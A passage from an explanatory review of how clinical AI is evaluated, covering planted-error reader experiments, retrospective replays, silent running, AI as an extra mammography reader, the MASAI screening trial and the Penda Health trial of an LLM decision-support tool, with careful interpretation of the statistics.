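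The estimates assume that readers treat advice the same way whoever the patient is, and testing that assumption requires a separate experiment. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* describes a suitable design. Fifty US physicians watched a video of an actor playing a patient with chest pain, either a white man or a Black woman, and then worked with an AI system on the patient's management. The physicians did not know that the researchers were also studying the patient's demographics. Random assignment makes this a fair test of how physicians respond, but with about 25 physicians per video, the margin of error on the difference in any one yes-or-no decision can be as wide as 28 percentage points. Such a trial could miss a bias large enough to matter to thousands of patients, and results from a single chest pain case are weak evidence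 of how the same physicians would handle a rash or a scan.

### How far the results carry over to hospitals

High error rates make the experiments efficient. If only one suggestion in 40 were wrong, each reader would have to judge hundreds of cases before researchers could measure a response. But the error rate may also change how readers behave. Someone who notices several bad suggestions in an hour may become suspicious, while someone who has seen 500 good ones in a row may stop checking. The experiments could therefore overestimate how many errors reach patients and still underestimate how likely a reader is to accept an error when errors are rare.

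The mix of cases is artificial too. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) studied radiologists on a set of mammograms of which half showed cancer, compared with less than 1% in ordinary screening. A reader who expects cancer in half the images has a reason to keep looking after the software has marked an image as clear.

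Participants also know that a careless answer won't harm a patient, and they usually lack the tools to check the advice. Chanda and colleagues told their physicians not to consult books or colleagues, and the session lasted 20 to 30 minutes. In a clinic, an unsure physician could order another test or call a specialist, but might have less time to think.

Most of the AI in these experiments was either simulated or older than what hospitals can buy today. The Spanish assistant ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and Chanda and colleagues chose an open model, Llama 4 Scout, because a clinic could run it on its own computers. Newer models should make fewer mistakes, but when they are wrong, readers may be just as likely to follow the advice, since that depends on the reader and on how convincing the mistake looks.

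These sessions were too short to show how years of working with AI affect a reader's own skill. Sánchez's search found only one direct study of this, by Budzyń and colleagues. It took place at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without the AI, experienced endoscopists found an adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before it was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after. The study compared two periods without random assignment, so changes in the patients or the season could account for some of the fall.

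## Studies that run AI beside normal human reading

Experiments with planted errors show how readers react to bad advice. To find out what a real program adds when most patients are healthy, researchers run it on ordinary cases that human readers also judge in the usual way. Most of this work comes from breast screening, where many programmes already record two readers' opinions of every mammogram. It uses three designs:

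- In a replay, researchers run the program on past scans and work out what would have happened if it had taken a reader's place. They already know who later developed cancer, so they can count cancers that everyone missed at the time. But the original staff never saw the program's output, so researchers have to guess how people would have responded to it, or recruit readers to decide again.
- In silent running, the program reads live cases, but the people treating the patients do not see its output. This tests the software on current patients, scanners and computer systems. It reveals nothing about how clinicians would use the results.
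- When AI is an extra reader, two people read each scan as usual and the program can only add cases for another look. Patients really are called back, so researchers can count the cancers gained and the unnecessary recalls. The design does not show what would happen if the program replaced a person.

### Why replays need real arbitrators

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) combined 13 studies covering about a million screening examinations. Most of the studies replayed past examinations. Screening with AI found 1.01 times as many cancers as conventional reading (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.07) and recalled the same share of women.

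Some replays had little chance of showing that AI increases cancer detection. When the AI and the first reader disagreed, three of the largest used the original arbitration decision, or the second reader's opinion if the case had never gone to arbitration. If the AI flagged a cancer that both original readers had cleared, there had been no arbitration, so the replay used the second reader's opinion and counted the cancer as missed. All three found slightly fewer cancers with AI than with two readers, for example 6.37 against 6.97 per 1,000 women in an Australian replay.

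### The NHS arbitration study

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, avoided this problem by having people arbitrate again. They took past mammograms from 50,000 women at two London screening centres and analysed 45,602. Nearly all the excluded examinations were ones the program could not process, such as those of women with implants.

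The human arm used the original opinions of the first and second readers. The AI arm kept the first reader's opinion and replaced the second reader's with the output of a Google program. One centre sends only disagreements to arbitration, and the other sends every proposed recall. These rules produced 8,732 arbitrations across the two arms. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, made a new decision on each after looking at the mammogram, any earlier mammograms and the original readers' notes. In the AI arm, they also saw the boxes the program had drawn around suspicious areas, but not its scores.

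Readers arbitrated cases in both arms under the same conditions. If Warren and colleagues had compared new decisions in the AI arm with the hospitals' old ones, they could not have separated the effect of the AI from the effect of taking part in a study.

Sensitivity after arbitration was 48.0% with two human readers and 49.2% with AI as the second reader. Both figures look poor because the researchers counted every cancer diagnosed during 39 months of follow-up, long enough to include the next three-yearly screening. Of the 723 women with cancer, the original screening had detected 352, so arbitrators who repeated every original decision would have scored 48.7%. Some of the other 371 cancers may have been invisible on the first mammogram.

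The share of cancers flagged in each arm changed greatly at arbitration:

| When the cancer came to light | Women | Two humans, before arbitration | Two humans, after | Human and AI, before arbitration | Human and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the original screening | 352 | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Between screenings (interval cancers) | 136 | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| At the next screening | 235 | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
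| All | 723 | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |

Before arbitration, the AI arm flagged 70 more women with cancer than the human arm (473 against 403). After arbitration, the difference was 9 (356 against 347), which could easily be chance. The arbitrators also removed most false alarms, raising specificity from 88.2% to 96.8% in the AI arm and from 91.3% to 96.5% in the human arm. The AI arm therefore performed about as well as two readers and, with the AI excluding some cases, needed 46% fewer initial readings but 53% more arbitrations. Using AI did not lead to noticeably earlier diagnosis.

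Warren and colleagues decided in advance that the AI arm would pass if it was no more than 5 percentage points worse on sensitivity or specificity. That is a generous limit for specificity, since a 5-point fall from 96.5% would more than double the false alarms. The differences they found were much smaller than the limit, and the researchers accept that they could have set a stricter one.

### Whether the arbitrators failed

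The arbitrators overruled the program on 93 women it had correctly flagged. The original screening had found cancer in 13 of these women, 28 had interval cancers, and 52 had cancers that were found at the next screening. This looks like failed oversight, because the people checking the software turned its correct answers into wrong ones.

But a program can flag the right woman for the wrong reason. Specialists had marked the location of the cancer for 84 of the 93:

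| Where the program's boxes were | Women |
|---|---|
| On the cancer, with no other boxes | 24 |
| On the cancer, with other boxes elsewhere | 20 |
| On one of the woman's cancers but not another | 4 |
| Not on the cancer | 36 |

In the 36 women with no box on the cancer, the arbitrators were right to reject the area that the program had marked. If they had recalled these women because of that mark, the clinic might have examined healthy tissue and sent them home, though further tests might also have found the cancer by chance. Some flags of this kind are expected by chance, because the program drew at least one box on about 7% of women who stayed free of cancer. If it had flagged women at random at that rate, it would have flagged about 26 of the 371 later cancers, but it flagged about 105.

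Even when a box was in the right place, the arbitrators may not have been able to recognise the cancer. The specialists who marked the locations knew the later diagnosis, so they could mark where a cancer eventually appeared even if little was visible on the earlier mammogram.

The arbitrators could also look at earlier mammograms, which the program does not use. A spot that has not changed in three years is less worrying than a new one. About 75% of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, compared with about half of all women who went to arbitration in the AI arm. The readers said that the earlier images changed their decision in about two-thirds of the cases that had them. The program had also drawn more misleading boxes on these women's mammograms, an average of 1.27 per woman, compared with 0.52 for women with cancer in general.

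Most of the arbitrators' decisions to overrule the program were correct. They dismissed 2,307 of its 3,124 recalls of healthy women, but they also dismissed 93 women with cancer, a ratio of about 25 to 1. By the reasoning behind net benefit, this is worthwhile if missing a cancer at this screening does less harm than 25 unnecessary recalls. The cancers were also difficult to find, because only about one arbitration in 15 concerned a woman with cancer.

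The 13 cancers that the original screening had found are more troubling, but they are not evidence of a problem specific to AI. In the human arm, the arbitrators dismissed 26 of the 352 cancers that the NHS had originally detected. Readers can disagree about the same mammogram, and these readers knew their decisions would not affect anyone's care.

It would therefore be too harsh to call all 93 decisions failures of oversight. The strongest case for doing so is in the decisions about the 24 women whose only box was on the cancer, although some of those cancers may have been barely visible. The arbitrators removed false alarms, but they also removed most of the earlier detection that a hospital might hope to gain from the software. Warren and colleagues suggest that the program should use earlier mammograms, draw fewer stray boxes, and show its confidence level and the type of abnormality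 it has found. They did not test whether these changes would help arbitrators recognise more of its correct recalls.

### Silent running on live cases

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of the same Google program, ran it on past mammograms from 115,973 women at five NHS screening services. With the same 39-month follow-up, the program's sensitivity was 54.1%, against 43.7% for the first human reader. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% against 95.2%. When the researchers counted only cancers found at the original screening, the program's sensitivity was 91.3%, so comparisons with other products should use the same definition.

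Kelly and colleagues also calculated that using the program as the second reader would increase the number of cancers flagged by 17.7% at services that arbitrate every recall and by 20.2% at those that arbitrate only disagreements. These figures count cancers flagged before arbitration, and the arbitration study showed how much of such a gain can disappear when people make the final decision.

The researchers then ran the program silently at 12 screening sites in London between November 2023 and February 2024. It read 9,266 live cases without influencing anyone's care. They had set its cut-off separately for each of the two services that ran the sites, using mammograms from about 2016. After about two weeks, the program was recalling far more women than expected:

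| | Program's recall rate at the old cut-off | First reader's rate | Program's recall rate at the new cut-off | First reader's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10% | 4.7% |

Kelly and colleagues wanted the program's recall rate to be no more than 2 percentage points above the first reader's. They raised the cut-off, which brought the rate to that limit at the first service, but at the second it was still more than 5 points above the first reader's.

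The program distinguished women with cancer from those without it equally well in the replay and the silent run. Its area under the curve was 0.98 in both, meaning that a breast with cancer would score higher than one without about 98% of the time. But its scores had shifted. If a new machine raises everyone's score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same but more healthy women cross a fixed cut-off.

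Kelly and colleagues blame several changes over the years between the two sets of mammograms, including newer X-ray machines, human readers who had become more cautious about recalling women, and a different mix of cases. In the replay, the program had already recalled 10.9% of women examined on a newer Hologic model, compared with 6.3% on the older one. But only 4,692 of the mammograms, about 4%, came from the newer model, too few to make much difference to the overall recall rate.

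A silent run can show within weeks that a program recalls too many women, but it takes much longer to show missed cancers. Kelly and colleagues followed the women for only three months, during which routine screening found 73 cancers. Nobody recalled a woman because of the program alone, so any cancer that it spotted and the human readers missed would probably have counted as a false alarm. The researchers therefore used the recall rate as a substitute for accuracy when they chose the new cut-off, and they could not tell how many more cancers the higher cut-off would miss.

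Silent running can also expose faults unrelated to patients or scanners. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) described a program at a Toronto children's hospital that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. Its area under the curve was 0.90 on past images but 0.50, no better than guessing, on live ones. It flagged every kidney in the live test, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity was zero.

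The infants in the live test were younger, and more of the blocked kidneys were on the right side, but adjusting the program for age and side barely helped. The main cause was that the developers had trained the program on JPEG files, while the live images were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs before analysis raised the area under the curve to about 0.85. The team then retrained the program on the old and new images together and tested it on a second set of live cases, where it scored about 0.91. The team needed a second set because it had used the first to find and repair the fault, so good results on the first would have been weak evidence that the repair worked elsewhere.

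Hospitals can also use silent trials to choose a program's settings. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS evaluation in which radiologists did not see the AI's results, which were reviewed afterwards to decide how to configure the AI. Silent trials have no standard method, and Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a worldwide review found huge variation in how researchers conduct them and measure the results. A hospital that hears a product "passed a silent trial" therefore needs to ask how long the trial lasted, which outcomes the researchers counted and whether they later changed the software.

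### Differences between groups of women

Warren and colleagues found no notable differences between the AI arm and the human arm in groups defined by age, ethnicity, deprivation, breast density, type of X-ray machine and whether the woman had attended before. This is weak evidence of no difference, because 25 of the 29 groups contained fewer than 300 women with cancer. Black women made up 9% of the study, so if cancer was as common among them as overall, there were about 65 cases, and sensitivity could be estimated only to within about 12 percentage points.

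In small groups, a difference of a few women can also look serious. The AI arm's sensitivity was 5.7 points lower on images from Siemens machines, but that group had only 35 cancers, so the gap was two women. It was 6.0 points lower for women with no recorded ethnicity, a gap of five women out of 83. Warren and colleagues call these analyses exploratory because they did not design the study to test individual groups or adjust for the number of comparisons.

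The Siemens result still deserves a larger test, because Siemens machines supplied only 0.9% of the AI program's training images but make up 16% of the machines in the NHS programme. The companion study provides a better test, since one of its services used only Siemens machines. Kelly and colleagues reported essentially consistent performance across manufacturers, despite the difference between older and newer Hologic models.

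Even 115,973 women were too few for some comparisons. The program's sensitivity for women of mixed ethnicity was 4.8 points below the first reader's, a difference of one woman among the 21 with cancer. In the most deprived tenth of areas, the program did 7 points better than the reader but still failed the test for being no worse than the reader, because the true difference could have been anything from 10 points worse to 24 points better.

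Both studies may also have missed the women most at risk of poor care. To be sure that healthy women were free of cancer, the researchers replaced most of those who had no follow-up screening with others who had one. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that this may have removed underserved women who could not attend regularly. Their silent run did not make up for this, because two months of cases from two services were too few to compare groups.

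### AI as an extra reader

When AI is an extra reader, the people who review its flags make decisions about real patients. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, tested this approach on 15,356 women at a German screening unit. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. The AI program, Transpara, scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Any that scored 10 went to the meeting where the radiologists decided whom to recall, even if both had cleared it.

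| | Two radiologists | Two radiologists and AI | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms discussed at the meeting | 1,403 | 2,264 | 861 |
| Women recalled | 689 | 838 | 149 |
| Cancers found | 105 | 115 | 10 |

The AI increased the number of cancers found by 9.5%. For each extra cancer, the radiologists discussed 86 more mammograms and recalled 15 more women. The radiologists' own readings led to about one cancer diagnosis for every 7 women recalled.

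The benefit to patients depends on which extra cancers the program found. Nine of the ten were invasive, and all nine had features typical of slow-growing tumours, some of which might never have caused trouble. The program missed 13 cancers that the radiologists found, including four triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type. These numbers are too small to establish a pattern, but they are a reason for caution about using the program without a second human reader. Lehnen and colleagues estimated that one radiologist and the program together would have found 111 of the 115 cancers, more than the two radiologists found. They calculated this by averaging the radiologists' results and did not observe a radiologist working with the AI.

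Extra flags need not produce as many unnecessary recalls. In Aberdeen, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, used a program called Mia as a backstop for 10,889 women. When routine reading had cleared a woman but Mia recommended recall, two or three senior readers looked again. Sossavi and colleagues give figures for a similar design in ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study. In each study, the extra cancers and recalls can be compared with the same women's results from human reading alone:

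| | Women | Extra cancers per 1,000 women | Extra recalls per 1,000 women | Extra recalls for each extra cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 55,581 | 0.3 | about 2 | about 5 |
| Germany | 15,356 | 0.7 | 9.7 | 15 |
| Aberdeen | 10,889 | 1.0 | 5.1 | 5 |

The Aberdeen readers were much more selective than the German ones. Mia flagged 1,345 women whom routine reading had cleared, and the readers recalled 55 of them (4%), 11 of whom had cancer. The German radiologists recalled 17% of the women whom only the AI had flagged. The programs, cut-offs and screening intervals differed, so the readers' judgement may not explain the whole difference.

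The Aberdeen readers spent 30 seconds or less on 63% of the flagged mammograms, and over half of their dismissals were because the mammogram showed no notable change from earlier images. De Vries and colleagues interpret this as evidence that senior readers can assess and override the AI quickly. That may be true, but the London arbitrators also dismissed flags because of earlier images, and follow-up showed that some of those women had cancer. The Aberdeen team does not yet have three years of follow-up, so it cannot tell how many of the 1,290 women whose flags were dismissed will develop cancer.

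Arbitrators had already dismissed four of the 11 extra cancers during routine reading. The AI's flags gave the readers another chance to correct these mistakes.

The live test also showed gaps in coverage that a replay might have missed. A computer fault kept the images of 4,992 women from reaching Mia, and Mia could not process another 1,260 examinations. Routine readers still checked these women's mammograms, but only 63% of the women who attended screening had the additional AI check. Mia's maker had recommended recalibrating it beforehand, but the team lacked the time and approvals. Mia flagged 14.6% of mammograms, up from 13.0% in an earlier replay at the same centre.

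De Vries and colleagues also recorded Mia's results silently for every mammogram it read, which let them simulate 17 ways of using it. In their preferred version, Mia replaced the second reader when it agreed with the first that a mammogram was clear, and still acted as a backstop. This would have found 10.4% more cancers than routine reading while recalling slightly fewer women. The simulation assumes that first readers would work just as carefully knowing they might be the only person to look at the mammogram.

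Even live studies can change how people read. Routine reading in Aberdeen found 9.7 cancers per 1,000 women during the study, up from 8.0 in the earlier replay. De Vries and colleagues suggest that longer gaps between screenings during the pandemic may explain part of the rise, and that readers may also have done better because they knew about the study. All the women had the same kind of human reading during the study, so the researchers could not compare these readers with others working without an AI backstop.

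## Randomised trials in patient care

When a hospital adds AI to its routine, other things change too, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects from those of the AI. A randomised trial assigns patients at random to care with or without AI. If enough patients take part, the two groups will be almost alike in age, health and characteristics that were not recorded, so a difference in outcomes too large to be luck must come from the care.

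Clinicians in randomised trials make real decisions with the AI's output in front of them, whereas researchers who test AI on old scans can only guess at what clinicians would decide. But the trials compare two whole ways of working, each with its own staff and rules about who looks at what, so researchers usually can't tell which part caused a difference in results.

### Why interval cancers are a better test

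Screening trials can report the number of cancers found sooner than any other result, but the number is easy to misread because every cancer counts as an equal success. A cancer that AI-supported screening finds and ordinary reading would have missed might have caused a lump within a year or two, or it might have caused no symptoms before the next screening, which would have found it. It might also never have caused the woman any problems, in which case she has been overdiagnosed and may have unnecessary surgery.

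Interval cancers are the missed cancers that surface soonest. Their number will fall if the software helps radiologists find such cancers, but not if it only helps them find harmless ones.

Not every interval cancer is a reading error, however. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening mammograms of 119 women in a Swiss programme who later had interval cancers. For 82 of the women (69%), they saw no sign of cancer even on the second look. Even a perfect human reader would therefore have caught fewer than a third of these cancers at screening. Interval cancers are also rare, at fewer than two per 1,000 women screened in Sweden, so a trial that counts them must be very large.

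Trials of AI in colonoscopy have counted what the doctor finds. Sánchez describes a trial of 685 patients by Repici and colleagues, in which software that marks suspicious growths on the video raised the share of patients with at least one adenoma found from 40.4% to 54.8%. In another trial, with 1,058 patients, the share rose from 20.3% to 29.1%. Because the effects were large and patients were randomly assigned, there is little doubt that the software helps doctors find more adenomas. But the gain in the first trial was mostly in growths under 10 mm, and neither trial counted how many patients later developed bowel cancer.

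### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial is the largest randomised test of AI in cancer screening, and its main outcome was interval cancers. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 106,106 women came for screening at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022, and 172 of them declined to take part. A computer randomly assigned the other 105,934 to groups after their mammograms were complete. The radiologists knew which group each woman was in, but the women and the staff taking the images did not.

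In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, Transpara, the program from the German study, first scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring up to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists saw the score from the start but were told to switch on the program's marks only after reading the images without them. They were also told to recall every woman in the highest-scoring 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

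Hernström and colleagues showed radiologists the score early to create what they call a beneficial bias, in which a radiologist who knows that a mammogram is high-risk looks harder, and one who knows that it is low-risk raises fewer false alarms. In the experiments with NHS readers, a similar tendency made people miss cancers that the software had not marked. If the same thing happened in Sweden, there would be extra interval cancers among women with low scores.

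The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women in the top 1%, despite the instruction. Hernström and colleagues credit the radiologists' judgement with keeping false alarms low.

The final results appeared in January 2026, in Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Together with the 2025 figures, they give this picture:

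| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with almost the same number of false alarms, and it needed 44% fewer readings. The increase in cancers found is well established, with a 95% confidence interval of 9% to 51%. The interim report on the first 80,000 women put the increase at about 20%, so it must have been much larger among the last 26,000. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning to work with the program, or trusting it more as they saw recalled women turn out to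 have cancer. Chance may also have contributed.

### Why "12% fewer" is not an established reduction

News reports focused on the interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), citing The Lancet, reported that the method "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the years after screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced 12% fewer interval cancers, and Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported significant decreases. AuntMinnieEurope's headline, *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, cannot be literally right, because interval cancers are by definition those that screening did not find.

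Lund University is correct that there were 12% fewer interval cancers, 82 compared with 93, but the difference is 11 women out of more than 105,000. If the two kinds of screening were equally good, each of the 175 interval cancers would have been about as likely to occur in one group as in the other, and a gap of 11 or more would occur by chance about four times in ten.

The interval cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women in the AI group, though the true figure could lie between 0.70 fewer and 0.28 more. A trial would need about 1,900 interval cancers, and therefore more than a million women, to have an 80%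 chance of confirming a real 12% reduction.

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial. Like the NHS arbitration study, it tested whether a new method was no more than a preset margin worse than the old one. This design makes sense when the new method has some other advantage, such as needing fewer radiologists. The margin was 20%, so AI-supported screening would pass if the whole confidence interval for the ratio lay below 1.20. It passed, with an upper limit of 1.18. The trial was not designed to show that AI reduced interval cancers, which would have required the whole interval to lie below 1.

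The margin is a judgement about how much harm would be acceptable. An increase of 20% would be about one extra interval cancer for every 2,800 women screened. The result was also only narrowly within the margin, because two more interval cancers in the AI group would have taken the upper limit, calculated the same way, past 1.20.

Gommers and colleagues also compared the types of interval cancer. The AI group had fewer invasive cancers (75 against 89), fewer large ones (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). All three differences favour the AI, but they are not independent evidence, because one cancer can belong to all three categories. The researchers called the comparison descriptive. If each cancer of an aggressive subtype had been equally likely to occur in either group, a gap at least as wide as the one observed, the largest of the three, would still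 arise by chance more than one time in ten.

The rise in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%, was statistically significant. Sensitivity here means the cancers found at screening as a share of those plus the interval cancers, which was 338 of 420 in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the control group. Finding more cancers at screening raises this figure even if interval cancers don't fall. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, like the control group, instead of 82, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%, so about two-thirds of the improvement comes from the extra cancers found at screening. The value of the improvement therefore depends on what kinds of cancer those were.

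### Possible overdiagnosis

Two randomly assigned groups of this size should develop about the same number of cancers. But by the end of the two years, doctors had diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group, a gap that chance alone would produce about one time in fifty. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers than screening without it, while the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. The remaining 65 must be some mixture of chance, cancers in the control group that will be diagnosed later, and cancers that would otherwise never have come to light.

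The types of cancer found are somewhat reassuring about overdiagnosis. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread beyond where they began. Low-grade in situ cancers are the main worry in overdiagnosis, and each group had three. Compared with the control group, the AI group had 12 more high-grade in situ cancers, which often become invasive, and nine more intermediate-grade ones, which Hernström and colleagues accept might add to overdiagnosis. AI-supported screening also found 16 triple-negative cancers, which are aggressive, compared with six in the control group.

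But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the lowest grade. Some of these may have been growing so slowly that the woman would have died of something else before the cancer harmed her. Earlier detection ought eventually to mean fewer large tumours, but the trial gives only weak evidence of this. Tumours over 2 cm found at screening (44 against 48) and large interval cancers together came to 82 in the AI group and 96 in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

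Experts disagree about how to interpret these figures. When only the interim results were available, Segnan and Ponti, two Italian commentators quoted by Springer Medicine, asked whether the extra in situ cancers were overdiagnosed. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* later interpreted the small, invasive, node-negative cancers as a sign of real benefit. That may be right, but both early detection and overdiagnosis would produce small tumours that have not reached the lymph nodes. Sánchez points out that none of MASAI's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

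Later screening rounds could show whether the 65 cancers were found early or overdiagnosed. If they were found early, the control group should have more cancers than the AI group in the next round, and the two totals should become equal. If a gap remains after several rounds, the cause is probably overdiagnosis. This comparison works only if the control group continues to have ordinary reading, because AI would find harmless cancers in those women too. That may be hard to arrange, since Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have already begun to introduce AI-supported screening.

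Another Swedish trial uses a main outcome that is less easily inflated by finding harmless cancers. In *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, researchers randomly assigned women with a clear mammogram and an AI score in the top 6.9% to have an MRI scan or not. The main outcome is advanced cancer after 27 months, defined as an interval cancer, an invasive tumour larger than 15 mm or one that has spread to the lymph nodes.

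### The Penda Health trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, ran a randomised trial of AI Consult, the LLM tool that gives clinicians green, yellow or red signals on their notes, at 16 Penda Health clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and no medical degree, do most of the work there.

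The researchers randomly assigned the 103 officers, not the patients, to work with or without the tool, because an officer who used it for only some patients might apply what she had learned from it to the others. Between April and July 2025, the officers saw 9,691 enrolled patients, and the main analysis covers 9,347 of them.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned care at a hospital or emergency department, or having a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, a harmful prescription or death. Research assistants telephoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians on an independent panel judged each reported event without knowing whether the officer had used the tool.

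Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08), meaning that the odds of failure (the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment did not) were 23% lower with the tool. The raw counts give a ratio of 1.08, or odds 8% higher with the tool.

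#### How the raw and adjusted figures can disagree

The reversal is possible because the two groups were not spread evenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, officers with the tool saw 1,088 patients and officers without it saw 401. At the Pipeline clinic the figures were 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics are sicker than at others, a group that has more of its patients there will have more failures whatever its officers do. A hypothetical example with two clinics shows the effect:

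| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 failures in 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 in 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 10 in 1,000 (1.0%) | 45 in 3,000 (1.5%) |
| Both clinics | 100 in 4,000 (2.5%) | 85 in 4,000 (2.1%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall because three-quarters of its patients are at the clinic where more treatments fail anyway. Statistical adjustment makes the groups more comparable by accounting for the clinic and, in this trial, the individual officer. The trial had many patients but randomised only 103 officers, so an imbalance still arose by chance.

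The adjusted figure is the better one to use, since the researchers' analysis took account of clinics and officers throughout. It still deserves caution, because it relies on a statistical model and the result changed direction when that model was applied. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker support than it seems, because each clinic had only about 12 failures on average and the model used for these estimates pulls those for small clinics towards the overall result.

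After adjustment, Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool prevented five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 prevented to one caused. A benefit is possible, but the trial was too small to confirm it. The researchers had planned for enough patients to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%.

### Better-rated notes and better health

An earlier study at the same clinics had seemed more promising. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among the clinicians with the tool. The researchers came mainly from Penda Health and OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model the tool uses.

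That study did not show that patients recovered faster. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 2026 trial had similar results. Expert reviewers of 2,000 visits more often rated the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the thoroughness of the notes as good when the officer had the tool, but treatment failure did not clearly fall.

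One reason is that most people who visit a primary-care clinic get better whatever the clinician does. By Korom and colleagues' figures, clinicians without the tool made a diagnostic error in about a third of visits, but treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in the trial. Even if diagnostic errors had caused all of those failures, a tool that prevented 16% of them would reduce treatment failure from 20 patients in 1,000 to about 17, whereas the trial was designed to detect a fall to 10.

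Other errors cause harm later. An officer who overlooks high blood pressure may raise a patient's risk of a stroke in ten years, and that will not show up in two weeks of telephone calls. Treatment also helps only if patients buy the medicine and take it.

The ratings may exaggerate the improvement, because the reviewers judged written notes. AI Consult comments on those notes, and in the 2026 trial officers could copy its suggestions into them. A diagnosis can therefore look better justified even if the officer examined the patient no more carefully. In the 2025 study, LLM grading of the same visits showed larger improvements than physician grading (a 22% fall in treatment errors, against 13%), possibly because LLMs give higher ratings to notes that follow an LLM's advice.

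Agweyu and colleagues also counted specific actions, which are harder to improve just by writing better notes. They found no clear difference in whether feverish patients received the right antibiotics, in unnecessary malaria treatment, or in how often officers diagnosed high blood pressure and started treating it. Some of these groups were small (only 29 patients in one arm and 30 in the other had a malaria prescription). Even so, the results don't fit well with the title of the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, since the clear improvement was in how reviewers rated the notes.

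### What officers did with 1,000 red alerts

The 2026 trial also provides direct evidence about human oversight of an LLM in a working clinic. AI Consult shows a red alert when it judges that something in the notes could be seriously wrong. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and what the officers did next:

| Panel's view of the advice | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 |
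| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 |
| Neutral | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 |

The panel rated 91.8% of the advice as safe. Officers followed it fully in 195 of 1,000 cases, partly in 573, and not at all in 232. The panel judged the officers' decisions to follow or not follow the advice unjustified in 716 cases.

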